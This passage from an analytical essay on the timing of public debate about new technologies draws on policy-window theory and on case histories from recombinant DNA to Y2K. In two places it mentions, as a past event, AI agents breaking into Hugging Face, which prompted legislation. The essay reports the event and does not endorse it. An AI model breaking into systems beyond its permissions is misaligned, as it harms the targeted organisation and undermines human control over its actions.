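One of those conditions comes from comparing lead times with the point of no return. De Jong's scale measures how much people know about a technology, not how long they would need to respond. Quantum computing is immature, but some organisations need ten or twenty years to replace their encryption, so a debate that waited for level 4 could come too late for them. People can follow the scale closely when D + L is short, but if it is long, they have to discuss consequences while the technology is immature and accept that some of what they say will turn out wrong.

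### Proposals that wait for an event

A proposal can also sit unused for years and then become law within months. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens after interviewing people who worked on US health and transport policy. In his account, problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently, like three streams. A "policy window" opens when someone can join a recognised problem to an available proposal while politicians are receptive. A worsening statistic or a sudden disaster can open the window.

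Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, narrows Kingdon's idea of a focusing event to an event at a particular time and place. Such an event can focus attention if it is rare and harmful, affects a definite community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. Nobody can tell how strong its effect was until afterwards, and Birkland looked for effects in the two years after an event.

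There is good evidence that such events change what politicians talk about. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their policy area. Interest groups often responded by trying to widen the issue or contain it. Changes in policy are less certain. In a later paper, Birkland warns that an event doesn't guarantee any change. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it needs something else alongside it, which Kingdon called an accompaniment.

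Early discussion can leave behind proposals for governments to use after an accident. Congress had argued since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, without passing a comprehensive law. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, legislators could draw on more than a decade of bills and hearings, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany and Britain each acted on plans they already had. Germany decided within months to close its reactors, which it had first planned to do under a 2002 phase-out law that its government had weakened only the year before the accident. Britain kept its plans to build new reactors.

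The window for action after a disaster closes quickly. Birkland observes that advocates hurry to link their proposal to the disaster, while opponents try to delay until people start to think about the cost. A group that starts drafting after the disaster may still be drafting when attention has moved on. Having a proposal ready shortens D. Specialists had been discussing the safety frameworks and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act for years before the Hugging Face break-in.

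However, a window helps whichever proposals are ready, good or bad. Advocates will usually claim that their measure would have prevented the disaster, and Birkland argues that a large event soon becomes a symbol that each side interprets in its own way. Early discussion is therefore worth more if critics have had time to attack the proposals. This doesn't require the general public, since officials and specialists can draft a bill and find many of its faults. But politicians also have to be receptive, and a small group of experts has little influence over whether they are.

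This route also needs a visible harm before the point of no return. The first successful decryption would open the window too late to protect encrypted traffic that someone has already recorded.

### Three warnings compared

Scientists warned about recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and mirror bacteria before anyone had observed the harm.

| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
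| Warning | 1973 to 1974 | 1974 | December 2024 |
| State of the technology | A new laboratory method | A large, established industry | Nobody can make one, probably for at least a decade |
| Who took part | Biologists, then residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts | Chemists, consumers, firms and governments | Mostly scientists, research bodies and funders |
| Main decisions | National guidelines in 1976 and a city law in 1977 | Aerosol bans from 1978 and a treaty in 1987 | Advice not to create them |
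| What lasted | The guidelines and a city safety committee | A treaty that governments have tightened several times | Too early to say |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learnt to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread disease. In July 1974, about a year after the method had become practical, a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they had assessed the danger. Laboratories largely complied.

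About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much American medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976. D was two years from the letter to the guidelines.

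Journalists attended Asilomar, but specialists made the decisions. The general public became involved the following year, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for experiments of moderate risk. The city council of Cambridge held crowded hearings in June and July 1976 and imposed a halt on such work that lasted seven months. It appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former councillor, but no molecular biologists. After questioning scientists on both sides, the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The council enacted these recommendations in February 1977.

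The residents closed a gap in the rules, although they found no danger that the biologists had missed. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, whereas the city's law also applied to private companies. A successor to the safety committee that the law created still oversees such research in Cambridge. The hearings clearly did not drive the industry away, since the city has become one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

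Waiting would probably have been enough to avoid the feared harm. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and no disaster followed when the NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards. This looks like a false alarm, though the early precautions may have prevented some smaller accidents. But the biologists could not have known that in 1974, and their pause delayed a limited set of experiments by about seven months. That was a small delay given the risk of an irreversible harm of unknown likelihood. Most of this caution came from discussion among experts.

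### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning in June 1974. They calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The warning was early because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, although CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years.

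Rowland went to the press within months. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before the federal government acted, and the United States banned most of them from 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Public discussion achieved what experts could not have achieved alone, because consumers could switch to a pump or a roll-on at almost no cost. It did little to reduce the use of CFCs in refrigerators and industrial solvents, and world production rose again in the 1980s.

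Negotiations between governments took longer, and they show the kind of serial depth that Ord was unsure about. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but not to cut CFC use. In May, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted this, though the chemists had expected a gradual thinning. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They later agreed to a full phase-out, and rich countries ended production by 1996.

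The treaty is a less clear case of a focusing event helping a ready proposal than it first appears. When governments signed it, scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. Results from flights over Antarctica, released about two weeks later, tied the hole firmly to chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the talks had not relied on the hole. It probably still made ministers more willing to sign, though nobody can say by how much.

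The CFC treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, and rich countries took another nine years to end production. If that process had started when the ozone hole was reported in 1985, it would have finished in 2007, and governments would have had to work twice as fast to finish by 1996. They did complete the phase-out eleven years after the hole was reported, but by then they already had a signed convention, spray cans had been converted, and there had been a decade of research on the chemistry and on substitutes.

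In 2009, a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs and production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The worst losses came decades after 1985, so a late start could probably have prevented a catastrophe, but it would have left more chlorine in the air for longer, and more people would have developed skin cancer. The early discussion was therefore worth having even though R for the catastrophe had not been close.

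### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things have a mirror image, as a left hand mirrors a right. Mirror bacteria would be built from the reversed forms, but none exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms could cause severe and irreversible harm to people, animals and plants, and published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning. They thought nobody would be able to create one for at least a decade.

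They recommended that nobody try to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence appears that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They did not ask for limits on single mirror-image molecules, some of which may make useful medicines. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

The subject came up in February 2025 at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings on it that June and September. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. None of this was legally binding. Much of the argument was about how far short of a living organism research should stop, because a broad limit could hold up useful chemistry and a narrow one might leave most of the steps toward an organism unrestricted.

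This discussion started far too early to be about consequences on de Jong's scale, but by Ord's reasoning it is well timed because a good part of it is course setting. No company sells a product that depends on mirror organisms, and few researchers have built a career on them. A funder can decline an application today and lose almost nothing, whereas in 1974 the makers of CFCs had factories and customers to defend.

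Specialists noticed the danger and wrote the recommendations, mainly for the laboratories and funders that would have to act on them. Newspapers reported the warning widely, but nothing has yet depended on what most voters think. That could change if governments want a ban that also applies to people who do not need grants.

If the 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria are right, waiting for visible harm would not be enough. A living organism that spreads can't be recalled, so the harm could become visible only after it was too late to reverse. The scientists could perhaps have waited five years for better knowledge and still had time to act. But by then more laboratories might have committed themselves to the work, and the delay would have saved little more than the cost of some meetings. If laboratories follow the advice not to make mirror bacteria, nobody will learn from experience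 whether the bacteria would have been dangerous.

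## How early publicity shapes public opinion

So far, scientists and funders have dealt with mirror bacteria largely without voters' involvement. Hanson has argued that many new technologies do better that way. In a blog post apparently from 2010, he doubted that humanity gains when people imagine and widely discuss a technology long before it arrives.

### Hanson's case against early publicity

Hanson compared voters to a man who thinks irrationally about a former lover, and whose friends may prefer not to pass on news of her. He guessed that voters think just as badly about technologies that are decades away. They discuss them in far mode and use the debate to declare where they stand on family values, materialism, inequality or the nation. These declarations have little to do with how anyone would use the technology, and Hanson thinks they usually hold back something useful.

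When a technology such as the contraceptive pill or the web arrives without warning, he argued, people mostly ask whether they would like to use it. He thought that if people had known thirty years ahead how the pill would change sexual behaviour, or how readily they would give up their privacy online, they might have blocked or heavily regulated both technologies. His examples of technologies that people had fought over in advance were in vitro fertilisation (IVF), genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which works with materials on the scale of atoms and molecules.

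Hanson made an exception for people who might develop a technology, since imagining it early could inspire them. But he saw no way to reach them without also frightening everyone else, so he concluded that he should avoid making his own speculations too accessible. Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson and Brian Wang tonight on Fast Forward Radio* quotes him complaining that most people care about the future only as "a place to tell morality tales about who today is naughty vs. nice".

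Hanson's remedy is the decision market. Traders bet on a measurable result under each of two policies, and the organisers return the stakes on the policy that the government doesn't choose. Suppose traders expect life expectancy in 2040 to be 84.2 years if a country permits a new gene therapy and 83.9 years if the country bans it. The prices then favour permitting the therapy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposed governing a whole country this way, with voters choosing the goals and speculators choosing the means. Hanson expects traders to think practically even about distant things because they lose money when they are wrong.

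Decision markets work least well over the long periods that worry Hanson. At 5% interest, a contract that pays $100 in thirty years is worth about $23 today, so a trader who finds one priced 10% too low gains little more than $2. In the discussion under *Hewitt on Futarchy*, a critic wanted the markets' efficiency examined more closely before anyone relied on them. Such markets are also vulnerable to public criticism. In July 2003 the American defence research agency DARPA cancelled a market in Middle Eastern politics that Hanson had helped to design, a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. According to *prediction markets*, the attackers had misrepresented the project.

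### The pill and the web

Neither the pill nor the web was a new idea when it arrived. The Austrian physiologist Ludwig Haberlandt proposed hormonal contraception in 1921, and opponents attacked him for it until his death in 1932. In a 1945 magazine article, Vannevar Bush described a desk that could link documents. Ted Nelson began work in the 1960s on Xanadu, a worldwide system of linked texts, which a reader of Hanson's post raised as an objection. But most voters had heard of none of this, so Hanson's description of the pill and the web as "unheralded" is fair if it means that the general public was not arguing about them.

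About six million American women were taking the birth control pill by 1965, five years after regulators approved it as a contraceptive. The pill arrived suddenly but still became part of symbolic politics because it joined an old fight over birth control. Connecticut made it a crime to use any contraceptive until the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1965. Japan did not approve the pill until 1999, partly because officials feared it would spread sexually transmitted diseases.

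Practical enthusiasm also had a drawback, because asking "would I like to use this?" doesn't help much when the user can't see the harm. The first contraceptive pills contained far more hormone than women needed, and some users suffered blood clots. Many learnt of the risk only from Senate hearings in 1970.

The web became the subject of a symbolic fight within a few years. In 1996 Congress made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck down most of that provision the following year. The history of privacy supports Hanson's view better. In the 1960s the American government planned a national data centre that would combine records from several agencies, but dropped the plan after a public outcry about surveillance. Decades later people gave private companies much more information about themselves with little argument. It is a matter of opinion whether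 the outcry blocked something useful or prevented something dangerous, and Hanson's view depends heavily on the answer.

### IVF, genetic engineering and nanotechnology

People had imagined babies conceived outside the body long before IVF was possible. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane described the idea in the 1920s, and Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* made it notorious in 1932. When Gregory Pincus fertilised rabbit eggs in the 1930s, newspapers compared his work to the novel. The publicity probably hurt his chances of staying at Harvard, which did not keep him on.

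There is evidence that publicity hurt the British IVF pioneers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe. In 1971 the Medical Research Council refused to fund their work. Martin Johnson and colleagues studied the council's files and reported in 2010 that referees cared more about limiting population growth than about treating infertility, wanted more evidence from animals that the work was safe, and disliked how often the two men talked to the press. Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

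The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981. From 1975, American researchers could get federal money for IVF only if an ethics board approved. The board found such research acceptable in principle in 1979, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and kept the approval requirement until 1993. As a result, American patients waited perhaps three years longer for IVF than British patients, and researchers went without federal money for eighteen years. Despite decades of worried speculation, about 60% of Americans approved of IVF in a Gallup poll taken weeks after the first IVF birth in 1978.

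Hanson returned to IVF in *Beware Policy Abstraction*, written after the 2024 American election. He argued that the dispute had faded with experience until IVF was "a non issue", and that regulation generally goes better when it responds to a record of actual problems. Opinion data mostly support him on IVF, since 82% of Americans told Gallup in 2024 that it was morally acceptable. But experience has not settled the argument about embryos. In February 2024, Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under a state wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment until legislators protected them. *Enjoy Your Biotech Ceasefire*, a commentary from the 2024 campaign, describes the political calm over biotechnology as temporary.

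Genetic engineering fared very differently in medicine and farming. Insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982, only nine years after biologists developed the method and despite the public hearings over recombinant DNA. American farmers began planting engineered crops widely in 1996, and these varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soya and cotton fields. European governments approved no new engineered crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few.

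The early debate over recombinant DNA was at least as fierce in the United States as in Europe, so it can't easily explain why Europeans and Americans came to view engineered food differently. The timing of the first large shipments of engineered soya to Europe may explain more. They arrived in late 1996, months after the British government admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef, when many Europeans had just stopped trusting official assurances about food.

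Controversy has held back some useful crops for a long time. In 2000, researchers announced Golden Rice, which was engineered to reduce vitamin A deficiency. The Philippines approved it for cultivation in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Some of the delay was technical, because the original plants produced too little of the nutrient. But opposition and slow approval caused a good part of it, and children went blind or died of the deficiency in the meantime. Golden Rice is probably the strongest example supporting Hanson's conclusion, though most of the opposition came after the rice existed.

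Nanotechnology fits his argument worst. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* warned in 1986 of tiny self-copying machines that might consume everything, and newspapers revived the idea in the early 2000s. Yet the American government has spent more than $40 billion on nanotechnology since 2001. Specialists and campaigners argued hotly, but the debate reached few other people. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports that in December 2006, 53% of Americans had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and another 28% had heard just a little.

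In *Beware Policy Abstraction*, Hanson adds nuclear power and AI to the list of technologies that people regulated badly because they feared imagined harms. AI is an awkward addition because many people took it up quickly despite decades of warnings about thinking machines from novelists, film-makers and philosophers. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users about two months later. Those users seem to have asked whether they would like to use it, just as Hanson says people do with a technology that arrives unexpectedly.

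All these examples share a weakness as evidence. People are most likely to argue in advance about technologies that touch on sex, birth, food or death, and they would probably have argued about those whenever they heard of them. So even if technologies publicized early meet more resistance, the publicity may not be the cause. One reader of Hanson's post tried and failed to think of a case where early discussion had clearly caused trouble. The refusal to fund Edwards and Steptoe comes close, but the referees also had other reasons.

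### When the technology may be harmful

Hanson grants that new technologies can do harm that the market doesn't correct, and that a rational public with enough warning could reduce it. He thinks the larger market failure is that inventors capture too little of the benefit of their inventions, so they invent too little. On that view, most of the technologies that a public debate might stop are worth having.

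Suppose nine out of ten new technologies are beneficial and worth 10 each to society, while one in ten is harmful and costs society 50. If early debate stops a share b of the beneficial ones and a share h of the harmful ones, the average gain per technology is

0.1 × 50 × h − 0.9 × 10 × b = 5h − 9b.

Debate then helps only if it is at least 1.8 times as likely to stop a harmful technology as a beneficial one. A quarrel about family values may well not be that selective. But if a harmful technology causes a loss of 200, the gain from debate is 20h − 9b, and debate is worth having even if it is twice as likely to stop a beneficial technology as a harmful one. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary consumer products and weakest for the rare technology that could do enormous damage, which is usually the kind that worries people who want to raise an alarm early.

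Leaded petrol shows the danger of relying on users' judgement. Drivers liked it because it stopped their engines from knocking, but the children who breathed the fumes had no say. Another reader of the post quoted Bill Bryson on the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton that enriched many people but also revived American slavery. The reader concluded that voters should have had to approve it, but hardly any of the people it harmed could vote in the 1790s. Early public debate protects people only if they can take part or somebody speaks for them.

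### Whether distance makes people think in symbols

The idea of far mode comes from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s. They proposed that people think about an event more abstractly the more remote it is, whether in time, space, likelihood or social distance. In a common test, researchers ask people whether "locking a door" is better described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Under the theory, people who imagine locking a door next year should choose "securing the house" more often than people who imagine locking it tomorrow.

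In 2015, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments and estimated the average effect of distance at roughly half a standard deviation. But journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this in 2022 and concluded that researchers had substantially overestimated both the effect and the evidence for it.

Experiments with a plan registered in advance avoid much of this problem. In 2021 Amber Sánchez, Christopher Coleman and Alison Ledgerwood published a large experiment of this kind, which compared how abstractly people think about tomorrow and about next year. They found an effect of 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46). This means that the average person thinking about next year thinks more abstractly than about 61% of those thinking about tomorrow, compared with 50% if there were no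 effect. The tendency is therefore probably real, but small.

Hanson's argument requires distance to make people moralise as well as think abstractly, and the evidence that it makes them moralise is weaker. In 2008 Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when they imagined it in the distant future, but Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić could not reproduce that result in 2014. The theory may even weaken his case. Trope and Liberman found that people deciding about the distant future give more weight to how attractive a goal is and less to how practical it is. Promising technologies should therefore look better when they are still far in the future, as nuclear power did in 1954, when the head of the American atomic energy commission predicted electricity too cheap to meter.

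These experiments also compare days with months or a year. Nobody has shown that distance in time alone makes people think differently about a technology thirty years away than about one five years away.

### What balanced information did to opinion

Experiments on nanotechnology give more direct evidence of how early information affects public opinion. Polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, so some observers expected others to like it too as they learnt more. The published version of the study by Braman and colleagues, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), calls this the "familiarity hypothesis".

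Braman and colleagues ran an online experiment with about 1,850 American adults in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatment for disease and cleaner water and air, and a paragraph on its possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then rated nanotechnology's risks against its benefits on a four-point scale.

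The researchers had also measured people's values with 30 questions. Hierarchical individualists accept differences of rank and dislike interference in markets and private choices, while egalitarian communitarians want more equality and put the group's needs first. On the scale below, 4 means the benefits greatly outweigh the risks, and 1 means the risks greatly outweigh the benefits.

| Group | Read the definition only | Also read about risks and benefits |
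|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information left average opinion unchanged but moved the two groups in opposite directions. They started 0.08 apart and ended 0.24 apart, with their order reversed. Braman and colleagues also explained the polls by arguing that people who were relaxed about technological risk were probably more likely to read about nanotechnology in the first place. People who already knew about nanotechnology were less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease too, and reading about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that.

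This is good evidence that information alone does not bring agreement, but the division was small. Even the egalitarian communitarians who had read both paragraphs stayed slightly above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Each of the four cultural groups had only about ninety readers of the longer text, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction.

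The experiment also can't show when to inform people, because everyone took part in the same two weeks. Readers would bring the same values to a text about a visible harm. Americans remain divided about climate change even though its effects are now easy to measure. Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become as contested as nuclear power. Nearly twenty years later it hasn't, which suggests that a division in an experiment need not become a political one.

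People's views of a technology seem to depend a good deal on whom they hear about it from. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, reports an experiment in which about 1,600 American adults read arguments about nanotechnology from advocates who appeared to hold particular values. Readers divided most when each advocate took the side that people with such values usually take, and much less when the advocates took the opposite side. A group that wants to publicise a future problem without starting a culture war should therefore look for speakers whom opponents of regulation trust.

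### Two vaccines

Dan Kahan, who led the nanotechnology research, made a similar argument in 2013 by comparing two vaccines. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer. In 1991 American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and most states later required it for school with little protest. By 2012 about 93% of American teenagers had received it. The HPV vaccine came on the market in 2006, but by 2012 only a third of girls aged 13 to 17 had received all three doses.

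Kahan blamed the way the public learned about the HPV vaccine. Regulators fast-tracked the vaccine and at first approved it only for girls and women. Its maker, Merck, then lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. The governor of Texas ordered this in February 2007, but the legislature overruled him. Many parents therefore first heard of the vaccine as a political fight about girls and sex, whereas they had heard of the hepatitis B vaccine from their children's doctor.

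The HPV vaccine reached most parents without warning and became a symbol within months, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's account of unheralded technologies. Kahan's comparison of the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines is imperfect, because doctors gave the hepatitis B vaccine during visits that infants already made, while the HPV vaccine needed three appointments at an age when healthy children seldom see a doctor. A quiet start also doesn't protect a technology from controversy for ever. In December 2025 federal vaccine advisers, newly appointed by a health secretary who had long criticised vaccines, voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby.

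### What organised dialogue changed

Careful organisers might be able to introduce an issue to the public well, and researchers tried this for nanotechnology in Britain and the United States. *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues, 2009) describes four half-day workshops, two in each country, where small groups of citizens discussed possible uses. People in both countries talked more about benefits than risks, and liked uses in energy better than uses in medicine and human enhancement. The researchers had expected national differences, because the two countries had regulated earlier technologies so differently. Participants also paid close attention to what each application was for, whereas Hanson would expect people discussing a distant technology to argue over grand symbols. The workshops were small and had no comparison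 group, so they show what such a discussion can be like but not how often it goes well.

In June and July 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation?, the country's largest public dialogue on a technology, about whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. It included some 600 public meetings and drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half the respondents said they never wanted to see such crops grown in Britain. But they had chosen to take part, and many already had strong opinions. In a representative survey soon afterwards, only 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the rest took neither side.

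The organisers had foreseen this problem and also recruited 77 people who had no record of involvement in the issue and met twice in small groups. These participants started out less hostile than the people at the open meetings. As they learnt more, they became more doubtful, but also more willing to accept some benefits, for instance in medicine.

The debate had little effect on policy. In March 2004 the government refused permission for genetically modified beet and oilseed rape but approved one variety of maize with conditions. Both decisions followed the results of field trials on wildlife. The maize's maker then abandoned it because it thought the conditions made it uneconomic. The debate also came too late to reach people before their opinions were firm, since modified food had been on British shelves in 1996 and supermarkets had since withdrawn it. Yet it was too early for the meetings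 to consider the official science review, which appeared after they had ended, or the field trial results, which came in October 2003.

Officials tried to start earlier with nanotechnology. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering called for public debate before "deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear". *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, by the physicist Richard Jones, describes the exercises that followed. In 2005 a citizens' jury in Halifax questioned six witnesses over eight evenings, and in 2006 and 2007 a project called Nanodialogues ran four exercises on particular uses, such as cleaning polluted groundwater with nanoparticles. Participants were generally excited about uses in medicine and renewable energy, and worried about toxic particles and who would control the technology. Jones reports that it was sometimes unclear what these exercises were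 meant to influence.

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, held a public dialogue to help it decide which medical uses of nanotechnology to support. It ran two workshops in each of four cities, with 22 members of the public in each group, and asked them about six possible topics. Participants favoured early diagnosis, because it would help people look after their own health, and drugs aimed more precisely at diseased tissue. They were uneasy about devices that would both diagnose and treat a patient, because these seemed to take control away. The council's expert advisers then recommended the two topics participants had liked best.

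Jones, who advised the research councils, believes the dialogue had a significant impact. Scientists, doctors and companies also gave their opinions, so nobody can say what the experts would have chosen without the dialogue. But it differed from GM Nation? in that about ninety people answered a narrow question before the council had made its decision, when their answer could still be used. The participants also rejected excessive caution, which is the opposite of what Hanson fears from early discussion.

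### Whether deliberation reduces division

One well-known test of deliberation dealt with current politics, not future technology. In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues held a deliberative poll over a long weekend near Dallas, where more than 500 American registered voters discussed immigration, health care and other disputed subjects in moderated groups. About 840 other people answered the same questions without taking part. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on most of the proposals that had sharply divided the parties. Each side's feelings towards the other also warmed by more than ten points on a hundred-point scale.

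Other groups have moved further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, without briefing material or moderators. Liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs met in separate groups, and both sides became more extreme.

An experiment in Finland suggests that the format explains at least part of this difference. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped people with similar opinions on immigration, but gave them balanced information, discussion rules and a trained moderator. The groups did not become more extreme, and those who had opposed immigration became somewhat more favourable to it.

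Few voters will spend a weekend discussing policy with briefing papers and a moderator. Somin argues in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2010) that most voters know too little about politics for the serious deliberation that advocates of deliberative democracy want. A small panel can still advise a government, as one advised the research council in 2008, but its members' changes of opinion don't spread to the millions who didn't take part. Those people hear about a future technology from newspapers, television and friends who mostly agree with them, in conditions much closer to those of the Colorado groups than to those of the moderated weekend near Dallas.

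## What warnings cost in trust, attention and unwanted interest

People who learn of a distant danger from a headline may later remember only that somebody predicted a disaster. Hanson told AI Impacts that if many people worry publicly about AI before the problem is acute, the public will come to see the worry as mistaken scaremongering and take it less seriously when it matters.

A sensible listener would lose trust in a group after enough false alarms, meaning warnings about harms that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. Suppose people think a group is equally likely to be well informed or careless, and that half of a well-informed group's warnings are right, compared with one in twenty of a careless group's. The group's first warning has a 27.5% chance of being right. The chance falls to about 21% for the next warning after one false alarm, and to about 15% after two. In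 the earlier example, a precaution that costs 8 and prevents a harm of 40 is worth taking if the chance of harm is above 20%. People would therefore act on the first two warnings and, if both were false alarms, ignore the third even if it was right.

But in this example, events had already proved the first two warnings wrong. If a group says that a technology may cause a disaster within fifty years, ten years without one are only weak evidence against the claim. Hanson worries that the public will treat a warning that has not yet come true as if it had been proved wrong.

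### What tornado warnings do to trust

The best evidence about false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After controlling for other factors, including the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning, it found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

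Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no clear effect of this kind. In 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to county records. In the average respondent's county, about 87% of warnings over five years had been false alarms, but respondents put the figure at 39%. Their guesses were almost uncorrelated with the records. Neither the true share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted to protect themselves.

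Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action, which puzzled the researchers. Asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% also said they would be more critical of it. They mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. But 868 respondents said they had once done nothing partly because an earlier experience suggested they were safe.

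Deaths are better evidence than people's accounts of their own behaviour, so I give more weight to Simmons and Sutter. Their comparison has a weakness too, since a region where storms are hard to read on radar might have both more false alarms and more deaths. A 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues partly reconciles the two results. People in counties with more false alarms took protective action less often, although they could not accurately estimate how common false alarms were. False alarms probably make people somewhat less careful, but they don't make people ignore warnings altogether.

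Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how American forecasters reduced false alarms this way, without getting any better at telling which storms were dangerous. The later warnings gave people less time to take cover.

These findings carry over only loosely to technology. A tornado warning comes from one official source, expires within an hour or so and requires people to spend a few minutes in a safe room. Each county in the survey had received about a dozen warnings in five years, so residents had a record to learn from. Warnings about technology come from many people, who often disagree. Testing these warnings takes decades, and acting on them may require new laws. Listeners can hardly work out a false alarm ratio,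 and probably rely on a few famous cases instead.

AI is a partial test of Hanson's fear. People had been warning about advanced AI for more than two decades when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and members of Congress still introduced bills within weeks of the break-in. They probably would not have done so if the public had come to see the whole subject as ridiculous. But nobody knows how Congress would have reacted without the earlier warnings.

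### The year-2000 problem

A warning can also lose credibility when people heed it and prevent the harm, because it then looks mistaken. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year-2000 computer problem.

To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of somebody born in 1940 would subtract 40 from 00 and get minus 40. A few programmers had pointed this out in the 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States.

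Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Banks, power stations and airlines kept working. The failures that did occur suggest the harm unrepaired systems could cause. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome. The United States lost information from some spy satellites for a few days, apparently because of a faulty repair.

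Italy and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain on preparing for the Y2K bug, and they had about as little trouble. Many American schools had also done little to prepare. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have fixed faults as they appeared.

Defenders of the repairs point out that countries that depended less on old, custom-built programs had less to fix. These countries also bought software that American companies had already repaired, and by starting late they could learn from others which equipment needed no attention. They therefore avoided trouble partly because of other people's spending. But this doesn't explain why so little happened in the American schools, unless their computers hardly mattered. The danger was probably real in large, old systems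 for banking and administration, but greatly exaggerated for much other equipment.

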